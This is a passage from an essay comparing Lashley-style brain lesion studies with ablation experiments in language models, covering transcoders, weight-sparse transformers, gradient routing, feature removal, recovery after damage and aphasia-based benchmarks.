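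Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders often learn directions that match single units. They examined 13 published transcoders and counted a direction as a match if it closely resembled one unit in both what activates it and what it adds to the model. Matches were a minority of the directions in most transcoders but accounted for roughly half of all activity in the later layers. The remaining directions also contributed little to a measure of how closely the transcoder matched the original layer's response to small changes in input.

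Units have limits, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen strongest activations at each position, which were about as easy to interpret as transcoder directions, but weaker activations of the same units mixed unrelated meanings. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their small networks, where many units represented one main feature strongly and others weakly. Units also did poorly on specific two-word phrases. Across 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder direction responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best unit almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three units that each had several meanings, while the transcoder combined units into a direction specific to red.

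Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the directions they sampled had no earlier unit whose activations correlated with theirs above 0.3. This looks hard to reconcile with the findings above, but they studied the running list, which collects the outputs of many layers, and there is no strong reason to expect its directions to line up with units. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each layer with its own transcoder and found few matching directions in early layers. A feature could start in one unit, or in a few, and become part of a broader direction once later layers have added to it.

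### Networks trained to be local

Another approach is to train a network so that its features stay in a few units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting most of a model's weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

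The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part held at its average value. These sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the sets in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. To close a string with the correct quotation mark, one model needed two units and one attention head. One unit detected an opening quotation mark, the other indicated whether it was single or double, and the attention head carried this information to the end of the string. Removing the sets for the tasks and leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance.

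The researchers also predicted a mistake from how one set of parts worked. These parts measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, questions the search for small sets. Its author repeated the main experiments and then set a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned to do it. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. When everything else is switched off, the remaining parts can work together in ways they never do in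 the intact model, and rescaling increases their effect.

In another task, the original model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time on a kind of sentence left out of the search, but many of the sets found for that task almost always chose the wrong one. This is a strong objection to treating "enough when everything else is off" as evidence of how the model normally works. However, the author mostly set the switched-off parts to zero, and acknowledges that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful results. The author also attributes the problem to the search, not to training with few weights. The objection applies less to Arora and colleagues, because they chose units by their credit in the intact model, not by searching for a combination that gave the right answer.

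Gao and colleagues estimate that models with most weights forced to zero need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. In the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other jobs. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tests whether individual weights in these models have a meaning that holds across all the training text, not just within one task.

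Training can also assign a subject to a specific part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the experimenter decide which weights each piece of training data may change. For example, the experimenter might let texts about biology change only the weights of 100 chosen units. Switching off those units afterwards should remove what the network learned from these texts. Cloud and colleagues report that this works even if the experimenter labels only some of the relevant data, which suggests that once a region has begun to specialise in a subject, the network also uses it for unlabelled texts on that subject.

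This method also hurts performance. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared ways of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. With gradient routing, the finished model predicted text only about as well as a model trained on lightly filtered data did after a fifth of its training. These experiments show that networks can learn with a local code, but the drop in performance gives some idea of why ordinary training produces so many units shared between features.

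### Removing a feature along its own direction

The matrix model's fourth prediction was that removing an item's direction destroys that item and does little harm to the rest, as long as the directions are nearly orthogonal. Superposition complicates this because some features may have directions that are far from orthogonal. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together often got opposite directions, so removing everything along the line they share would delete both.

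A sparse autoencoder offers a more selective kind of removal. It subtracts a direction only when its strength is above zero. For two features of length 1, we can calculate how much of the second feature's reading disappears when an experimenter removes the first. (The calculation assumes that the autoencoder reads a feature by multiplying the activations by its direction and replacing negative results with zero.)

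| Angle between the two directions | Loss when the whole line is removed | Loss when the autoencoder subtracts the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | None | None |
| 120° | 25% | None |
| 180° | 100% | None |
| 37° | 64% | 64% |

Subtraction solves the problem for features that point away from each other, but not for features with similar directions. The eleven directions for San Francisco lie close together, so removing one would weaken the others without deleting them. A model may also represent a concept as a combination of directions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that directions for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together be enough to identify New York City. The city would then have no single direction to remove, and removing either of the two would also affect how the model represents many other places.

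Experiments support part of the prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of transcoder directions linked to addition in Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on sums fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. But these directions closely matched single units, so the result fits a local code as well as a distributed one. Templeton and colleagues found that removing a direction changes a related answer, but the concept may remain, and other concepts may be harmed. The best evidence that an experimenter can change one item and spare most others still comes from rank-one edits to facts, which use directions constructed for the purpose.

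The prediction therefore holds best when the experimenter knows the item in advance and can work out its direction from examples. Researchers have found many directions that affect the behaviour we would expect them to, but they have rarely shown that removing one deletes a whole concept and leaves the rest intact.

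## Where brains and artificial networks differ as objects of lesion studies

Lashley's results suggest that removing parts of a system one at a time may never locate a memory, because no single part holds it. But he studied living rats, which differ from trained networks in ways that affect what a lesion can show. These differences make the concern less relevant to networks in some ways and more relevant in others.

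### A tenth of a cortex and a single unit

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 units each, or 458,752 units in total, not counting its attention layers. In *Age-related neuronal loss in the rat brain*, Morterá and Herculano-Houzel (2012) broke rat brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that belonged to neurons. The cortex, without the hippocampus, had 14.9 million neurons at one month of age and gained another 11.8 million by two months, for a total of 26.7 million.

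| Share removed | Units in the model | Neurons in the rat's cortex |
|---|---|---|
| One unit's share (0.0002%) | 1 | 58 |
| One layer's share (3.1%) | 14,336 | 830,000 |
| Smallest lesions in Thomas's reanalysis (4.5%) | 20,600 | 1.2 million |
| 10% | 45,900 | 2.7 million |
| 50% | 229,400 | 13 million |

Even the smallest of these lesions destroyed a larger share of the cortex than deleting a whole layer would remove from the model. Lashley could measure a lesion only to within about 5% of the cortex, or 1.3 million neurons. The comparison is rough because he measured area, not cells. A unit is also a larger target than its share suggests, because the model uses the same unit at every word of a text.

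If Lashley and Wiley's curve held down to one unit's share of the cortex, a rat that normally makes 38 errors would make about 0.0006 more, which no maze experiment could detect. The curve is also an average over lesions of a million cells or more, so it can't show whether a few of those cells matter far more than the rest, as a few units do in language models.

Lashley's lesions were too large to remove the cells for one habit and spare the cells around them. Ablating a single unit in an artificial network may remove too little to have any effect, as with any one of the six units that make Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a vowel. This difference in scale weakens his results as evidence about single units, but it gives no reason to expect a search for them to succeed.

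### What a surgeon cuts by accident

Early experimenters removed cortex with knives, suction, heat or jets of water. *A robust role for motor cortex* explains that these methods made it hard to confine a lesion to one area and could damage structures below the cortex or fibres that only pass through the area. A surgeon who damages the blood vessels on the surface of the cortex may also kill tissue beyond the cut. Some researchers destroy cortex this way on purpose, by stripping off the membrane that carries those vessels.

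*Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes two cases in which such damage misled researchers. In one, monkeys that had lost either the amygdala or the hippocampus were only slightly worse at recognising objects, while monkeys that had lost both were much worse. This pattern resembles the OR circuit, in which either part is enough, but the surgeon had to damage the neighbouring cortex to reach the two structures. Later lesions of that cortex alone caused similar losses, and a toxin that destroyed both structures but spared the cortex and passing fibres caused no such loss.

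The other case concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. After researchers removed it by suction, monkeys were slow to learn when the rewards for two objects switched. Monkeys learned normally when researchers instead destroyed it with a toxin that kills neurons but spares passing fibres. Researchers then used suction on a small part of the area, chosen to cut the fibres, and this also slowed learning. Part of the original account survived, because monkeys with either kind of lesion stayed interested in a food even after eating their fill of it.

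A lesion in one part of a rat's brain might cut fibres that distant parts depend on, which could have made a habit look more widespread than it was. Larger lesions would cut more fibres. However, Lashley's straight cuts through the cortex rarely had any effect, and he and Wiley found that the depth of the damage did not explain which rats did badly. Fibre damage may have contributed to mass action but is unlikely to account for it.

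An experimenter who ablates a unit in an artificial network changes only that unit. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists this among the reasons artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can also record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, they know the strength of every connection, and colleagues elsewhere can study exactly the same network. Lashley and Wiley could not explain why rats with nearly identical lesions performed so differently. With a network, they could have made the same lesions in identical copies, undone them, and tried many others.

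Researchers can also remove specific information from an artificial network in ways that no surgeon could from a brain. Millière and Buckner describe one method, iterative nullspace projection. To remove the distinction between singular and plural, for example, the experimenter trains a probe to detect it in the network's activations, removes the direction that the probe uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats this until no probe of this kind succeeds. If the model then makes more grammatical mistakes, it was probably using that information. The method works even if no single unit encodes the distinction.

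Removing exactly the intended parts of a network can still have unintended effects. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting parts to zero can cause disruptions that do not occur naturally in the model. In brains, according to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, silencing too much tissue exaggerates an area's importance, but sparing part of the area can leave enough to support the behaviour. Damage to a network cannot spill into surrounding tissue, but an experimenter who removes only four of the six units for "an" may still miss what the group does.

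Precision weakens the warning, because researchers can rule out explanations that Lashley could not. But parts that work together are still hard to find. Testing every unit of the model above takes 458,752 ablations, and testing every pair takes about 105 billion.

### Recovery after the damage

Lashley waited ten days after an operation before he retrained his rats on the maze, whereas an experimenter who ablates a unit usually tests the network immediately, with its other weights unchanged. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed how much this difference can matter.

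Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. In an earlier experiment, rats had kept this skill when tested five to ten days after losing their motor cortex. The researchers used a drug to briefly silence a much smaller part of the motor cortex in five trained rats. The rats' paw movements became disordered and their success rate dropped sharply. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after surgery it performed as well as before.

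They found the same contrast in zebra finches, where they could look for its cause. A small area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the song broke down into something like the babbling of a young bird. The same dose just above Nif had no such effect. They destroyed Nif in five other birds, and when these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

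To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain in four birds while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern was back to normal by the third. HVC had evidently relied on excitation from Nif and took time to adjust to the loss. The birds that had lost Nif on both sides had not sung in the meantime, so practice can't explain their recovery. In a computer model, HVC recovered when each neuron adjusted its own sensitivity to restore its usual level of activity.

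Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour requires the area's activity but no information from it. An "instructive" area supplies information that the rest of the system lacks. Suddenly silencing either kind of area can abolish the behaviour.

Ablation is more like sudden silencing than like Lashley's lesions. In the earlier example, removing the one very large entry from a model's running list makes all the others reach the next layer about 16 times too large. Dividing them by 16 would restore the layer's normal input. The unit that supplies the large entry is permissive, and the network could recover from its loss by changing a single number. Researchers could test for such cases by retraining only a damaged network's scales and constants and checking which abilities return.

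Other animal experiments show the same gap between early and late tests. Technology Networks' *The Brain Bounces Back* reports on mice that had learned to detect a pole with their whiskers. The day after losing the relevant cortex, they did about as badly as mice whose cortex the experimenters had silenced with light. A day later, they had returned to their original 75% success rate. Bell and Bultitude describe similarly conflicting evidence about two areas that control eye movements in monkeys. Destroying either one causes only brief problems, which suggests that each can work without the other. Yet when researchers temporarily silenced one and electrically stimulated the other, the eyes often failed to move.

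Recovery after a brain lesion is hard to interpret. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that the damaged area may never have been directly involved in the behaviour, or another area may have taken over. Behaviour can also recover without neural activity fully returning to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, songbirds permanently lost the output of many inhibitory neurons in HVC. Their songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal.

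*The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to judging claims about parts of networks, is right that an ablated network never gets to recalibrate. The finches are a counterexample to its other claim, that a lesioned brain cannot adapt to the damage. Brains can also compensate at once, as networks do in self-repair. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues labelled the 6% of CA1 cells that had been active while mice were in a place they associated with cocaine. When the experimenters silenced those cells, other cells that had been quiet immediately became active.

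These findings weaken the part of the warning based on small lesions having no effect. A rat that ran the maze normally ten days after an operation might have failed on the first day. When ablating a unit in a network has no effect, slow recovery can't explain the result, though self-repair still can. A large effect should be interpreted more cautiously in a network than in Lashley's rats, because the network has had no time to adjust.

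### What "place" means inside a layer

Neighbouring neurons in the cortex often have related functions, so a small lesion tends to remove cells with similar functions. *The Neuroscience Lens* cites a map, based on 210 people, that divides the human cortex into 180 areas. Its makers drew boundaries where several kinds of evidence agreed, including structure, function and connections.

The units in a layer of a language model have no such neighbourhoods. In the toy layer with three units, the direction for "names Paris" was (1, −1, −1). If we list the units in the order 3, 1, 2 and move their weights with them, the direction becomes (−1, 1, −1) and the network gives exactly the same outputs. The number of ways to order a layer of 14,336 units has more than 53,000 digits, and every one of them gives the same network. Unit 500 is no closer to unit 501 than to unit 9,000. (The order of the units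 is arbitrary, but the units themselves are not, since features can line up with them.)

This difference affects what experimenters can learn from a lesion. Suppose an ability depends on 100 elements and an experimenter removes a tenth of the area or layer that contains them. If the elements are packed together, as they might be in a cortex, the lesion will usually miss them all or destroy most of them. If they are scattered at random, it will nearly always destroy between 4 and 16. Lashley's finding that location made little difference was therefore surprising in a cortex. The same finding in a layer of an artificial network would not be evidence that the units lack specialised roles, because removing a consecutive block of units there is equivalent to removing a random sample.

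Brains have neighbourhoods of neurons, unlike the layers of an artificial network. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that simple biological constraints, such as limited energy and space, rule out many arrangements that would be equivalent in an artificial network. Presumably a neuron's position matters because long connections take up scarce space. But not all nervous tissue is organised into neighbourhoods. Delahunt and colleagues point out that the receptor neurons for any one odour are spread throughout a moth's antennae, so local damage does not remove the response to that odour in particular.

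Each part of a network still has a location in other senses. It belongs to an early or a late layer, and to an attention layer or a layer of ordinary units, and it acts at a particular word of the text. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models kept their scores on the general knowledge test MMLU after losing 40% of their layers. By contrast, Ji and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the level of guessing on the same test by removing a random 3% of units across the model. The models differed, and researchers who remove whole layers usually choose ones that seem dispensable, but the size of a lesion clearly doesn't predict the damage by itself.

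The warning about searching by position applies more strongly to artificial networks, because the units in a layer are not arranged in neighbourhoods. A neuroscientist who finds one relevant cell has reason to look at the cells next to it, but in an artificial network the next unit in the layer is no better a candidate than any other. Interpretability researchers therefore have to find related units by their activity, weights or effects.

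### Mazes and prompts

A rat can follow a maze by sight, smell or touch, and it can walk, shuffle or roll to the food. A text model receives only text, but a prompt can contain several clues to the same answer. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France, which is", either "Eiffel Tower" or "capital of France" could lead the model to "Paris". If an ablation blocks one route, the other may still produce the answer, just as Hunter supposed that a rat deprived of one kind of cue could follow another.

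Experimenters can remove information from a network's input without altering the network itself. To find out whether a rat relied on sight, Lashley had to blind it, which might change its behaviour in other ways. With a text model, the experimenter can delete the mention of the Eiffel Tower from the prompt and repeat the ablation on the same network. If the model also accepts pictures, which are closer to a second sense, the experimenter can leave out the picture.

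A rat's varied movements correspond to the text that a model writes before it answers. If a damaged model can't name the capital of France directly, it might list some French cities and then pick the right one from the list. Comparing its answers with and without this intermediate text would show whether it was using the text to work around the damage.

Some tests also allow more ways to reach the right answer than others. On a multiple-choice question, a model can do so by rejecting the wrong options. In the work that Fridriksson and colleagues cite, the models that kept their MMLU scores became worse at predicting text in proportion to the number of layers removed, so the multiple-choice test missed a real loss. The warning is weaker when researchers control the task, because they can rule out alternative solutions that were available in a maze. It applies more strongly when the only measure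 is a score on a broad test.

### Whether methods from neuroscience transfer

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. *The Neuroscience Lens* argues that neuroscience's standards of evidence apply to artificial networks "without modification". An experimenter should show that a part is necessary, sufficient and specific to the task, that the result holds in other settings, and that nothing else explains it. The guide recommends a table with one row for each group of parts and one column for each task. If removing each group mainly harms its own task, the groups are probably not parts that every task needs.

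Fridriksson and colleagues propose human brain damage as a standard for interpreting language models. Using data from stroke patients with aphasia, 214 for a picture-naming test and 184 for sentence completion, they built a statistical model that predicts the damage in 24 brain regions from a patient's mix of errors. They then disrupted layers of an artificial network that handles both pictures and text, gave it the same tests, and used the statistical model to predict a human lesion from the network's errors. They compared this prediction with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than chance in 67% of the conditions for naming and 68.3% for sentence completion.

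This is weaker evidence than it looks. The statistical model had learned which lesions go with which errors in patients, and the comparison used patients chosen for having similar errors. An invented mix of errors could therefore also produce a good match, as long as some patients made errors like those. Testing invented mixes in the same way would show how much the network itself contributes. Fridriksson and colleagues accept that a match does not imply the same mechanism. (Three of the researchers list an affiliation with the company ALLT.AI, and the team has patented the method for predicting lesions.)

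Roll and colleagues also think lesion methods are useful for studying language models, but their results are evidence against using human patients as the standard. They scored damaged models and 6,000 human responses for the same 19 symptoms; 5,000 of the responses came from people with aphasia. Some damaged models resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but the number and mix of symptoms both differed greatly between models and people. Roll and colleagues infer that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised and do not follow from the structure of language itself.

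Jonas and Kording are the best-known critics of the methods themselves. They lesioned a microprocessor and found parts that looked specialized but weren't. The table that *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends would guard against some such mistakes. Its basic pattern is the double dissociation, in which damage to A harms one task and spares another while damage to B does the reverse. This pattern is good evidence that two lesions have different effects, but it doesn't establish that each damaged part is a module for one task. Roll and colleagues recall that Plaut and Shallice produced double dissociations in 1993 by damaging an artificial network with no separate modules.

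Some neuroscientists have similar doubts about experiments on brains. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, caution that such experiments can be hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network. Ölveczky, who led the work on rats and finches, said of a precise tool that "the sharper it is, the more careful you have to be" (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

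Experimental controls, such as testing several tasks and comparing a chosen lesion with others of the same size, are the most likely to carry over from brains to artificial networks because they don't depend on what the system is made of. Conclusions about what a particular part does are the least likely to carry over, since similar errors can come from very different mechanisms.
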